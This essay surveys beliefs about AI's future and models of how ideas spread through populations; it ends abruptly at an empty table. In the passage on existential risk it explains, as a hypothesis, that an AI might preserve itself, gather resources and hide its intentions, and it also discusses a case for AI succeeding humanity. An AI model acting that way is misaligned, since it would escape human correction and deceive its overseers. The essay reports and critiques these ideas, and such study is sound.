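# How beliefs about AI and technology spread, and whether they change the pace of AI development

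## The main beliefs about AI and technology, and where they came from

People who build, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) hold strong, conflicting beliefs about where it leads. Some expect AI to end poverty and disease and want it sooner. Others think it could kill everyone. A few would be content for machines to replace humans. Many researchers think that talk of the future draws attention away from the harm AI systems do now. Most of these beliefs developed within the last sixty years, among fairly small groups of people.

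Such beliefs affect the technology itself if AI would have advanced faster or slower had investors, engineers or voters believed something else. This comparison assumes that the technical facts stay the same, so the same chips are possible and the same algorithms work for anyone who tries them.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought belief would make almost no difference to progress. Even if every government were in "deadly fear" of superhuman machines, he wrote, progress would continue, because whoever held back would hand the advantage to someone else. The investor Joe Lonsdale takes close to the opposite view in a blog post, where he argues that societies tend to work toward the stories they tell and that inspiring science fiction of fifty years ago preceded the space and digital ages. His dates are doubtful, since people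 had already walked on the Moon fifty years before he wrote the post, and even if the fiction came first, it may not have caused what followed. Vinge does give a mechanism, competition, but his claim is a prediction rather than a finding.

### Some terms

In this report, a belief is anything a person takes to be true or right, such as "AI will outperform people by 2030" or "nobody should slow it down". An ideology is a group's shared set of connected beliefs about how the world works and what people should do. Cultural evolution is the change in a population's ideas and practices over time as people copy some more than others. It does not imply improvement, since an idea can spread because it is catchy or because famous people hold it. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for an idea or practice treated as a unit that one person copies from another. This report uses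 the word in that sense, not for the internet jokes later named after it.

### The singularity, hoped for and feared

Much of the modern debate goes back to a paragraph the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

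Vinge gave the event its popular name, the singularity, meaning a point past which existing models of the world stop working. According to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann had earlier spoken in conversation of ever faster progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds. Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030.

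Techno-utopianism is the belief that technology will create a radically better or near-perfect society. People who hold this belief seldom like the name. They would say that disease, scarcity and perhaps death are engineering problems, which greater intelligence solves faster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a general principle, the "Law of Accelerating Returns", which states that each technical advance speeds up the next. In the 1990s the extropians, a group that hoped to settle space and to create or become "posthuman" minds, discussed these ideas on a mailing list that comes up repeatedly in this history.

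Good's proviso about docility leads to a darker belief, that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This possibility is called existential risk from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist most closely identified with this worry, begins a paper on the intelligence explosion by quoting Good's paragraph. Vinge admitted to "rampant technological optimism" in his essay, but he also listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

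The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the case in three premises. The first is that people can build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world. The second is that they could do so in the not-too-distant future. The third is that unless its makers take great care over its goals, the machine may develop very different ones and put them ahead of human welfare. Two theses support the third premise. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any goal gives a machine reason to preserve itself, gather resources and hide its intentions when that is useful.

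Critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, because the machine might know what humans consider wrong and not care. He concedes that the premise about goals has not been proven, and the premise about timing is a forecast. But the premises only have to be probable enough to worry about, not certain.

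The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form. Many of the argument's supporters came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and especially from longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Supporters of the argument want researchers to work out how to give AI the right goals before anyone builds a superhuman system. Yudkowsky and some others want AI research to stop until researchers have done this.

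### Accelerationism

Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, recalls in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that he coined the word more than ten years earlier for a movement that embraced technology as a way to reach a postcapitalist future. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, the philosopher Nick Land traces the idea back to Karl Marx, who in 1848 favored free trade because it would hasten revolution, and to the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who in 1972 recommended going further into the market to "accelerate the process".

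Land's own version is based on feedback. A thermostat uses feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, whereas Land thinks commerce and industry under capitalism stimulate each other in a runaway loop that grows for the sake of growing. Land writes of this process, "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." This is hardly a policy recommendation, since Land thinks societies are losing the time they would need to choose a policy. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to build a left-wing accelerationism that kept the technology and dropped the capitalism. Land thought technology and capitalism were inseparable, and Noys now sees very few postcapitalist accelerationists left.

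The pro-capitalist branch did better. In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. The name is a play on effective altruism, the movement whose caution about AI e/acc opposes, and it caught on mainly online. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, gave the reasoning:

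- Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. (The physicist Jeremy England is their source.) Life does this, and intelligence helps life do more of it.
- Companies, states and markets are larger organisms of the same kind, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
- By a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A civilization therefore adapts best when nobody suppresses variety from above, and heavy regulation suppresses variety.
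- People should therefore leave new technology to the market and help the process along, in keeping with the "will of the universe".

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a critic of both camps, argues in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that England's theory is speculative and does not extend to economics, and that what the universe favors does not tell people what they ought to do. A reader commenting under the original post made the second point better, with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. These objections succeed against the argument from physics but do less damage to the policy, which people can defend on ordinary free-market grounds.

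Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and co-founder of the browser company Netscape, did roughly that the following year. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology is left because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. Andreessen therefore favors accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and he calls the deaths that result from slowing it "a form of murder". The manifesto includes "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against technology, and it lists Beff Jezos, Kurzweil and Land as "patron saints". It also takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reverses his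 moral by claiming that the machine "works for us".

Andreessen denies being a utopian, but Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto offers considerable support for Meyer's view, since it looks forward to physical goods as cheap as pencils and a population of 50 billion or more. Andreessen's denial is fairer as a description of his method, because he wants change to come through trial and error in markets rather than central design.

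### Successionism

Successionism is the belief that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He did not object to this. In *Robot* (1999), he calls intelligent machines "children of our minds", and parents want their children to outdo them. The extropians took an early interest in his ideas, and the proceedings of their first conference include his "The Age of Robots" (1994).

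The most prominent recent advocate is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable. He said that no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can coordinate a different outcome. He also said that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things gain resources and power over time.

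People who fear extinction accept most of this. They disagree with Sutton about whether humanity could still prevent the outcome and how to feel about it. Sutton sees a great transition in the universe, from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to things that someone designed, and thinks people should be proud of it. Patel accepted all four steps but was still uneasy. Patel said that if the next generation of humans were going to be Nazis, it would be no comfort that they were human, and that people who want change should first ask what kind. Sutton answered that people who think the present is pretty bad, as Sutton does, will be more open to change, and added that change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, since it would then happen whether or not people agreed to it.

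In the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton warns against centralized control driven by fear. Successionism and e/acc overlap on this point, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* expresses "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Andreessen's manifesto, which calls the techno-capital machine pro-human, does not go that far.

### Present harms, and the TESCREAL label

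The fifth group works mostly under the name of AI ethics. Its members study the harm AI systems do today, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy, deepfakes, exploitation of workers and energy use. In a column for Prospect magazine, Ethan Zuckerman cites systems that use biased information to make decisions about criminal justice or welfare benefits, and training text that over-represents rich, English-speaking countries. Many in this group think that talk of extinction draws attention away from such problems, and some think companies encourage it for that reason. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, has called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

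Häggström, who sympathizes with the safety side, points out that this is partly an empirical claim. Attention to AI risk could leave less attention for ethics, or it could increase attention to the whole subject. Two preliminary studies from 2023 tentatively support the second possibility.

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Torres group several of the rival camps under the name TESCREAL. It stands for transhumanism (the use of technology to enhance or transcend the human body and mind), extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (close to extropianism), rationalism (a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason better), effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, summarizes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the values behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's,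 descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. In the Truthdig article, Torres describes e/acc as another variant and calls its quarrel with longtermism a "family dispute". Torres writes that on a map of ideologies five feet across, the two would be about an inch apart, with AI ethics some three feet away.

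Andreessen has embraced the label, according to Zuckerman. Many of the other people it covers reject it, and Ozy Brennan explains why in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But American Republicans and Democrats also share premises, such as support for voting and free speech, that would stand out to a medieval peasant, and nobody concludes that they hold the same beliefs. An effective altruist may well worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also thinks the argument over priorities depends on facts, because someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whether or not they accept longtermism.

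Gebru and Torres have a strong case that these movements share ancestry. Torres told the podcast Tech Won’t Save Us, in *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, that the extropian mailing list put Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others in touch with one another. An admirer of e/acc also supports the case in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, writing approvingly that the movement is about everything the extropian lists used to discuss. The label is much less useful for studying the pace of AI, because it groups people who want to stop AI research with people who want to speed it up. Torres also claims that the bundle "sparked the race to build AGI", but shared ancestry cannot establish that it caused the race.

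### What "pace" means

The pace of AI development is how fast the most advanced systems become more capable. It does not include how many people use AI or how much money AI earns. The most direct measures are scores on fixed sets of problems, called benchmarks, and the length of the tasks a system can finish, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Benchmarks stop being informative once systems get nearly everything right, so researchers have to keep replacing them, which makes it hard to compare systems across many years.

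Spending, computing power and release dates are easier to count, but they measure what AI systems can do only indirectly. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls arguing in 1978 that a crash program might reach humanlike performance in ten years, given a millionfold increase in computing power. In his 1988 book he predicted humanlike performance in forty years, on a $10,000 computer, and in his 1998 book he again predicted it in forty years, on a $1,000 computer. Computing power had meanwhile grown faster than he expected, yet the household robots he forecast in 1988 had not appeared. Similarly, a belief that persuades investors to spend more has changed spending, but showing that it has also changed what the best systems can do takes further evidence.

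### Why a belief spreads, whether it is true, and what it causes

These questions are easy to confuse. Andreessen writes that under free markets "the best and most productive ideas win", which would make success a sign of merit, but he also complains of "zombie ideas" that persist. Torres's objections to e/acc's thermodynamics are about whether it is true, not whether it attracted any engineers. Someone might adopt successionism because it is consoling, and it could still be correct. Even if Gebru and Torres are right that some of these beliefs descend from eugenics, that would not settle whether AGI is dangerous.

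A belief's effects also need to be considered separately from its truth. Suppose a forecast of human-level AI by 2030 persuades a fund to pay for a data center. The data center will run just as fast if the forecast is wrong. The funding is a truth-independent effect, which is an effect a belief has because people hold it, whether or not it is true.

The pace of AI development can change beliefs about AI. Häggström notes that as late as 2021, estimates of the time left until transformative AI tended to run to decades, but by 2024 they were often less than ten years, largely because AI systems had improved so quickly. Anyone who finds that enthusiasm and progress rose together therefore has to work out how much of the enthusiasm was caused by the progress.

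## Mathematical models of how ideas spread

Enthusiasm for AI may grow alongside the technology because people are responding to better systems or because they are copying one another. Mathematical models can separate these two causes, but only by leaving out nearly everything else about real people. A review in The New York Review of Books of one of the field's founding books defends this simplicity on the grounds that biologists have found models that try to include every factor a waste of time, because they end up as hard to understand as the world. People mostly invent the numbers they put into simple models, and use them to show what follows from an assumption.

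### Memes

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) argued that evolution can happen without genes, as long as there are things that make copies of themselves and some are copied more than others. He thought memes, such as tunes, catchphrases and ideas, meet this condition because people imitate one another.

Dawkins argued that three qualities help a meme succeed: longevity, fecundity (how many copies it produces) and copying-fidelity. The longevity of any one copy matters little, because the "Auld Lang Syne" in his head would die with him but other people would go on singing it. Fecundity matters much more. He suggested measuring a scientific idea's fecundity by counting its citations from year to year. Memes also compete, because a brain can attend to only a few things at once.

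It is hard to say where one meme stops and the next begins. Dawkins proposed that A and B are separate memes if some people believe A without B and others believe B without A. If almost everyone who believes A also believes B, it is convenient to treat them as one. By this test, effective accelerationism is more than one meme, because many people want AI left unregulated but have never heard of the movement's ideas about thermodynamics.

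Dawkins admitted that he was on "shaky ground" with copying-fidelity, because people change ideas as they pass them on. He had done so himself with the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers. He answered that the meme of Darwin's theory is whatever everyone who understands the theory has in common. This definition allows for individual changes, but it does not explain how so many people arrive at the common part. Dawkins also gave no equations, so his account cannot be used to predict how fast an idea spreads or whether it will die out.

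### Parents and peers

In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman used equations to describe how cultural traits spread. They modeled separately how people learn from their parents, from other people of their parents' generation, and from peers. Alex Mesoudi, a researcher in cultural evolution, rebuilds simple versions of their models in an online tutorial, *Model 6*.

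Let p be the share of people who hold a belief. A child adopts the belief if both parents hold it and does not if neither does. If the parents disagree, the child has an even chance of adopting it, plus a bonus of s/2 if the belief is appealing. Adding up all the possible couples gives:

new p = p + s × p(1 − p)

Most of the models that follow include the term p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who hold the belief. The term is small when almost nobody holds the belief, because there are few people to learn it from, and when almost everyone does, because few are left to persuade. Growth is therefore slow, then fast, then slow, and a graph of p over time is S-shaped.

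People often marry someone who agrees with them. If a fraction a of couples form this way, a belief's growth is multiplied by (1 − a), because its appeal matters only in families where the parents disagree.

A belief can spread faster when people look at more peers. Suppose that in each round, each person who doesn't hold the belief looks at a fixed number of peers and has a 10% chance of adopting it if at least one of them holds it. When 1% of people hold the belief, the chance of finding a holder is 1% with one peer and 4.9% with five. The belief takes about 48 rounds to go from 1% to half the population with one peer, and about 14 with five.

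Parents and peers may also influence young people in opposite directions, as they often do with smoking. In Mesoudi's example, the parents' bias against a habit is twice as strong as the peers' bias toward it, but each young person looks at five peers. The share of the population with the habit settles at about 60%.

The main beliefs about AI are recent and spread first among adults, so peers and admired elders have done more to spread them than parents have. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue in *Machine Culture* that recommender systems change whom people learn from, and that people have begun to learn from chatbots as they would from another person. In Mesoudi's model, a feed that shows each user more people who hold a belief would make the belief spread faster, even if it became no more appealing.

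### Content and conformity

People are more likely to copy some ideas than others. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson worked out the effects of several of these tendencies, called transmission biases, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

Content bias is a preference for an idea because of its own qualities. *Model 3*, another part of Mesoudi's tutorial, gives the examples of a more effective tool, a more memorable story and a word that is easier to pronounce. Experimenters have studied in particular whether people have this kind of preference for bad news.

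Conformity, in these models, means more than going along with others. If 70% of people hold a belief and a newcomer copies someone at random, the newcomer adopts it with a probability of 70%. A conformist adopts it with a higher probability than that. *Model 5* follows Boyd and Richerson in having each learner look at three people chosen at random:

- If all three hold the belief, the learner adopts it. If none does, the learner does not.
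- If two of the three hold it, the learner adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3.
- If one of the three holds it, the learner adopts it with probability 1/3 − D/3.

D is the strength of conformity, from 0 (random copying) to 1 (always following the majority). The chance that all three hold the belief is p³, the chance that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that exactly one does is 3p(1 − p)². Multiplying each chance by the matching probability of adoption and adding up gives:

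new p = p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is negative when p is below one half, so conformity makes rare beliefs rarer and common beliefs more common.

Content and conformity can go into one equation, where B is the appeal of the belief's content:

change in p each round = p(1 − p)[B + D(2p − 1)]

With B = 0.1 and no conformity, a belief that 5% of people hold gains about half a percentage point in the first round. The gains grow to 2.5 points a round as the belief approaches half the population, which it reaches after about 30 rounds. A round is however long people take to reconsider, which could be a week or several years.

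Now set D at 0.2. At a share of 5% the bracket is 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.9), or −0.08, so the belief shrinks, and it goes on shrinking until it is gone. The content is exactly as appealing as before. The bracket equals zero when

p = 1/2 − B/(2D)

which is 25% here. A belief that starts below 25% dies out, and one that starts above it takes over. Just above the threshold it moves slowly, needing about 18 rounds to go from 30% to 50%, compared with nine without conformity.

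The threshold depends on the ratio of B to D. With B still at 0.1, it is 37.5% if D is 0.4, about 17% if D is 0.15, and zero if D is 0.1 or less. The threshold also depends on how the modeler combines the two biases. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich treats them as shares of a person's attention, so more conformity leaves less attention for content, and his formula gives a threshold of 30% for the same inputs. The existence of a threshold is therefore more reliable than any particular figure for it.

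D can also be negative, which means that people favor unpopular beliefs. If D is −0.2 and B is 0.1, a rare belief grows quickly but stops spreading once 75% of people hold it, because it is then too common to attract more. A community that prides itself on unfashionable opinions could help a strange idea start spreading in this way.

### Prestige

People also copy ideas because of who holds them. Henrich and Francisco Gil-White gave the standard account in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001). Someone who wants to learn from a skilled person has to get close enough to watch, and offers deference in return. Others can see who receives deference and use it to find a good teacher more quickly. Learners often cannot tell which of a teacher's habits produced the success, so they copy many of them.

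Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, gives the example of Americans who shave their heads because the basketball player Michael Jordan does. He also cites a study of small farmers in the Netherlands who copied the methods of prestigious large farms, even when those methods clearly did not suit small farms. Richard Sutton's prestige could help spread his defense of AI succession in the same way. Sutton earned that prestige by working out how machines learn from reward. That work is poor evidence about whether machines ought to replace people, but listeners may trust him on both subjects.

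In the equation, prestige is a third number, P, added to B. With B at 0.1 and D at 0.2, a prestige advantage of 0.05 lowers the threshold from 25% of the population to 12.5%, and an advantage of 0.1 removes it. A few admired people could therefore start a belief that would otherwise spread only once a quarter of the population held it. This calculation treats P as constant, but P probably shrinks as the belief reaches ordinary people, because its holders are then no longer more admired than anyone else. By that point, the belief may be common enough to keep spreading without the advantage.

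### What a small community can do

The equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose instead that a town of 1,000 people contains a club of 100, whose members copy only one another. Forty people in the town hold a fringe belief, and B is 0.1 and D is 0.2.

Suppose 40 people in a town of 1,000 hold a belief. If they live all over town, they are 4% of the people anyone meets, and the belief dies out. If they all belong to a club of 100 whose members meet only each other, they are 40% of the people a member meets, and the belief spreads to all 100 members, who are then surrounded by people who agree.

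That is only 10% of the town. If the club disbands and its members mix freely with everyone else, the share of believers is below the threshold and the belief disappears, even among the people who started it. If the club instead merges with a neighboring group of 200, believers make up a third of the combined group, and the belief spreads to all 300. Those 300 are 30% of the town, which is enough for the belief to spread to the rest.

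A fringe belief that first reaches a small, tight community can thus survive where the same number of scattered believers would fail. It then spreads best through groups not much larger than that community. Small groups also make it easier to reach 25% by chance, since a group of 12 needs only three believers. The extropians' mailing list and the early effective altruists at least look like such communities. But isolation doesn't favor true beliefs, or beliefs that outsiders will find attractive. Most small groups with odd ideas presumably stay small, and historians rarely write about them.

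### Evidence from corn and contraceptives

Henrich tested copying against its main rival, which is that people weigh the evidence for themselves. In his model of individual learning, each person gets a noisy reading of whether a new practice is better, as a farmer does by planting a small patch of new seed. People switch when the reading is clear enough. In each round the share of users rises by

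P₁ − p(1 − L)

where P₁ is the chance that a person's evidence clearly favors the new practice and L is the chance that it is inconclusive. This quantity is largest at the start, when p is zero, and falls from then on. The curve therefore rises steeply at first and levels off, and it never looks like an S.

Henrich draws on a literature of more than 3,000 studies of how practices and technologies spread, and most of the adoption curves in it are S-shaped. Hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20% of the farmers in two Iowa communities and six more to reach 99%. He attributes the long, slow start to a small amount of conformity. Conformity could also explain why organizations that pay people to adopt a practice can often stop paying once 20% to 30% have adopted it.

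A government campaign in rural Korea promoted several contraceptive methods equally, yet whole villages settled on a single method, producing "pill villages" and "IUD villages". If people had each judged the methods on their own, each village should have had a mixture, or all the villages should have settled on the best method. In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) studied how conformity could evolve and produce such differences between groups.

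The village evidence is more convincing than the curves. Henrich acknowledges that other researchers have produced S-curves from individual learning by assuming that people differ in their aversion to risk in particular ways, but he considers those assumptions too narrow to explain such a common pattern. AI gives a simpler reason to doubt the curves, because his farmers face the same evidence every year, whereas AI systems have kept improving. If the evidence for a belief is weak at first and gets stronger, people who judge entirely for themselves will also change their minds slowly, then quickly. An S-shaped rise in the number of people who expect human-level AI soon would therefore not show that they copied one another.

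Copying is likely to matter more for other beliefs about AI. Nobody can run a small trial of human extinction or of a machine civilization the way a farmer can plant a test patch. In Henrich's terms, L is close to 1 for such questions, so people must rely on argument and on one another.

### Whether people copy ideas at all

The anthropologist Dan Sperber rejects the assumption that people copy ideas the way cells copy genes. A listener hears only words and has to work out what the speaker thinks, using what the listener already knows and expects, and so builds a new idea. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber points out that a chain of nearly identical items, each causing the next, need not involve inheritance. One person's laugh can set off a similar laugh in another, but the second person did not learn how to laugh from the first. Scott Atran, another anthropologist,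 writes in *The Trouble with Memes* (2001) that high-fidelity transmission of culture "is the exception, not the rule".

Sperber and Atran argue that ideas stay recognizable because people tend to reshape them into the same few forms, which Sperber calls attractors. For example, Häggström's case for AI risk depends on machines that pursue their own goals and may not care about people. Someone might retell it as a story about robots that hate us, because hatred is easier to imagine than indifference. If many listeners make this change independently, the hateful-robot version becomes common even though nobody preferred to copy it. Attraction can therefore repeatedly produce a belief that nobody currently holds, which cannot happen in the equation because a belief with no holders stays at zero.

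In their reply, *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted the premises but disputed what follows from them. They built three models.

The first model places beliefs about the Moon on a scale from 0 (it is a being with moods and intentions) to 1 (it is a large rock). Learners who encounter a belief in between infer one closer to either end, and they are slightly more likely to learn from people higher on the scale. The pull toward the ends, which act as attractors, is strong enough that everyone soon holds one of two beliefs, and the slight learning bias then determines which one prevails. Strong attractors therefore make ideas behave more like separate, copyable units. This result requires at least two attractors, because with only one, everyone ends up with the same belief and selection has no differences to act on.

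In the second model, learners misread another person's belief one time in five. If each learner copies one person, a belief that 90% hold falls to 74% in one round and 64% in the next, and the population soon approaches an even split. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common among them, the mistakes largely cancel, and the error for the whole population is about 2% at most. So a group can keep a tradition for a long time even if its members are bad at copying.

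The third model concerns skills, such as making canoes, that people learn from the best person available. Copies are worse than the original by an average amount α, with a spread of β around that average. In a population of N learners, average skill changes each round by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Skill can improve despite poor copying, because in a large group somebody's mistake will be an improvement, and everyone copies that person next. If α is three times β, 12 learners are enough. If it is six times β, the population needs 227. Henrich and Boyd warn that some religious beliefs may not improve in this way, because people tend to make the same mistakes about them. If the skill were persuading people that AI should go faster or slower, a large movement would find better arguments than a small one, where better means more persuasive and not more accurate.

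The two sides have since moved closer. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, say that much of the disagreement was only apparent, and that Sperber's misreadings of Boyd and Richerson were partly to blame. The two sides still disagree about how much attraction matters. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, hold that culture evolves, but that it does so by selection only in certain circumstances.

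Henrich and Boyd's models show that selection can work without exact copying, but experiments are needed to find out whether it is stronger than attraction for any actual belief. The equation with B and D seems safest to use for positions that come in a few distinct versions, such as wanting AI research to stop or to speed up. It is less suited to long arguments, which people may alter every time they repeat them.

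### Epidemics of stories

The economist Robert Shiller, in *Narrative Economics* (2017), applied the mathematics of disease to popular stories about the economy. The model, which the epidemiologists William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, divides people into three groups. Some have not yet caught the story (S), some are telling it (I), and some have lost interest (R). Each group is a share of the population, and the shares change as follows:

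- S falls by cSI, where c is the rate at which tellers pass the story on.
- I rises by cSI and falls by rI, where r is the rate at which tellers lose interest.
- R rises by rI.

Suppose that when the story is new, each teller wins over 0.4 people a week (c), and that 20% of tellers lose interest each week (r). A teller stays interested for five weeks on average and wins over two people in that time. The number of people each teller wins over, c/r, is called the reproduction number, and the story spreads if it is above 1.

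With a reproduction number of 2, the number of tellers grows until half the population has caught the story. It then falls, because each teller meets too many people who have already caught it. About 80% of people eventually catch the story, but no more than about 15% are telling it at any one time. The story's reach depends heavily on how quickly tellers lose interest. If 30% of them lose interest each week instead of 20%, the reproduction number falls to 1.33 and the story reaches only about 45% of people. If 40% lose interest each week, the reproduction number falls to 1 and the number of tellers never grows.

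Unlike the equation with conformity, this model has no threshold share of people who must hold an idea before it can spread. One enthusiast can start an epidemic among millions, given some luck in the first few weeks. The model also predicts that talk will die down even if no one refutes the story. News coverage and online discussion often rise and fall like this, which is the main point in the model's favor.

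People can lose interest in a story and still believe it. Someone who has stopped arguing about AI risk may keep working in the field for decades because they still believe the risk is real. In the basic model, people who lose interest also become permanently immune, but Shiller's 2019 book *Narrative Economics* describes fears about machines taking jobs that have returned several times since the nineteenth century. Modelers can let people become susceptible again, but each addition like this makes it easier to fit the model to any curve.

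A disease can also be too deadly to spread well. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, applies this to culture in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 a prophecy persuaded many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The belief did not outlast the disaster. Kulveit argues that ideas which destroy their holders die out, but that this would no longer protect people if ideas could spread mainly among AI systems, because those ideas could survive without humans. One reader replies that the Xhosa now number more than nine million, and another that ideas which don't need humans would tend to be indifferent to them rather than hostile. The prophecy is also a poor test of the theory, because its prediction failed in public, which could have ended the belief even if nobody had died.

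### Beliefs that take more than one contact

A person can catch a cold from one contact, but may want to hear from several people before joining a political movement. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy named this pattern complex contagion in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). They argued that people wait for several contacts because a claim is more credible when different people make it, a controversial act seems more legitimate when others have done it, and some choices are worthwhile only if enough people make them.

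The requirement matters a lot for rare beliefs. If 1% of people hold a belief and everyone has eight randomly chosen contacts, about 7.7% of people know at least one person who holds it, but only about 0.27% know at least two.

How far such a belief spreads therefore depends on the shape of the network. If people stand in a circle and each knows the two nearest people on either side, a belief that takes two contacts to spread can start with two neighbors and travel all the way around, because the next person along always knows two people who hold it. Replacing some of these ties with ties to random people elsewhere in the circle would speed up an ordinary disease, which could then jump across, but it slows or stops the belief. A distant acquaintance hears the belief from only one person, which is not enough, and the neighbors have lost a tie they needed.

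Centola tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and gave each person anonymous "health buddies". He randomly assigned each person to either a clustered network, in which a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies, or a random network. Everyone in a matched pair of networks had the same number of buddies. When someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received a message about it. Registration reached about 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks.

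Centola assigned the contacts himself, so the result cannot be due to similar people having chosen each other as friends, which is a serious problem in studies of natural networks. But registering for a forum takes only a minute, and changing careers because of a belief about AI presumably takes more reinforcement. The experiment did not test anything so demanding.

Complex contagion, in which people adopt an idea only after hearing it from several others, gives another reason to expect fringe beliefs to begin in close communities. Unlike conformity, it depends on how many of a person's contacts hold the belief, not what share of them do. Someone who needs to hear an idea from three people would be persuaded by 20 believers among 200 contacts, however many others disagree, but a conformist would not. Large online networks should therefore help complex contagions more than they help beliefs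 that face strong conformity.

### Following the people in front

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another, even if they have no desire to conform and no respect for prestige. In their model, people decide in turn whether to do something, such as invest in an AI company. Each person has a private piece of evidence that is right 60% of the time, and can see what earlier people did but not what evidence they had.

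The first investor follows her own evidence. If the second investor's evidence agrees with her choice, he does the same, and if it disagrees, he tosses a coin. Suppose both invest. The third investor can infer that the first had favorable evidence and that the second probably did too. Together these outweigh his own evidence, so he invests even if it is unfavorable. Later investors therefore learn nothing about his evidence from his choice. The fourth investor is in the same position as the third, as is everyone after, so they all invest in what is called an informational cascade.

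If each person's evidence is right 60% of the time, a cascade has begun after two people in 76% of cases, and after ten people in more than 99.9%. About 37% of cascades lead to the wrong choice, because acting in sequence hides information the group already has. If 101 people had pooled their evidence and voted, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

Cascades are also fragile. A thousand people may have invested, but their choices are based on the evidence of only the first two or so, and everyone can work this out. A modest piece of public news can therefore reverse the whole crowd's choice. Conformists would be much harder to move, because they are persuaded by the size of the majority.

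The cascade model fits investment better than it fits ideology. Investors often see one another's deals without seeing the analysis behind them. People who argue about AI risk publish their reasons at length, and others can check them, which should make cascades less common. Cascades may still occur, because many people notice who signed open letters and few read all the arguments.

### Telling the models apart

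In all these models, a belief held by few people can become common, so a rising number of believers is weak evidence for any one of them. The models differ in their other predictions.

| Model | What it predicts that sets it apart | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
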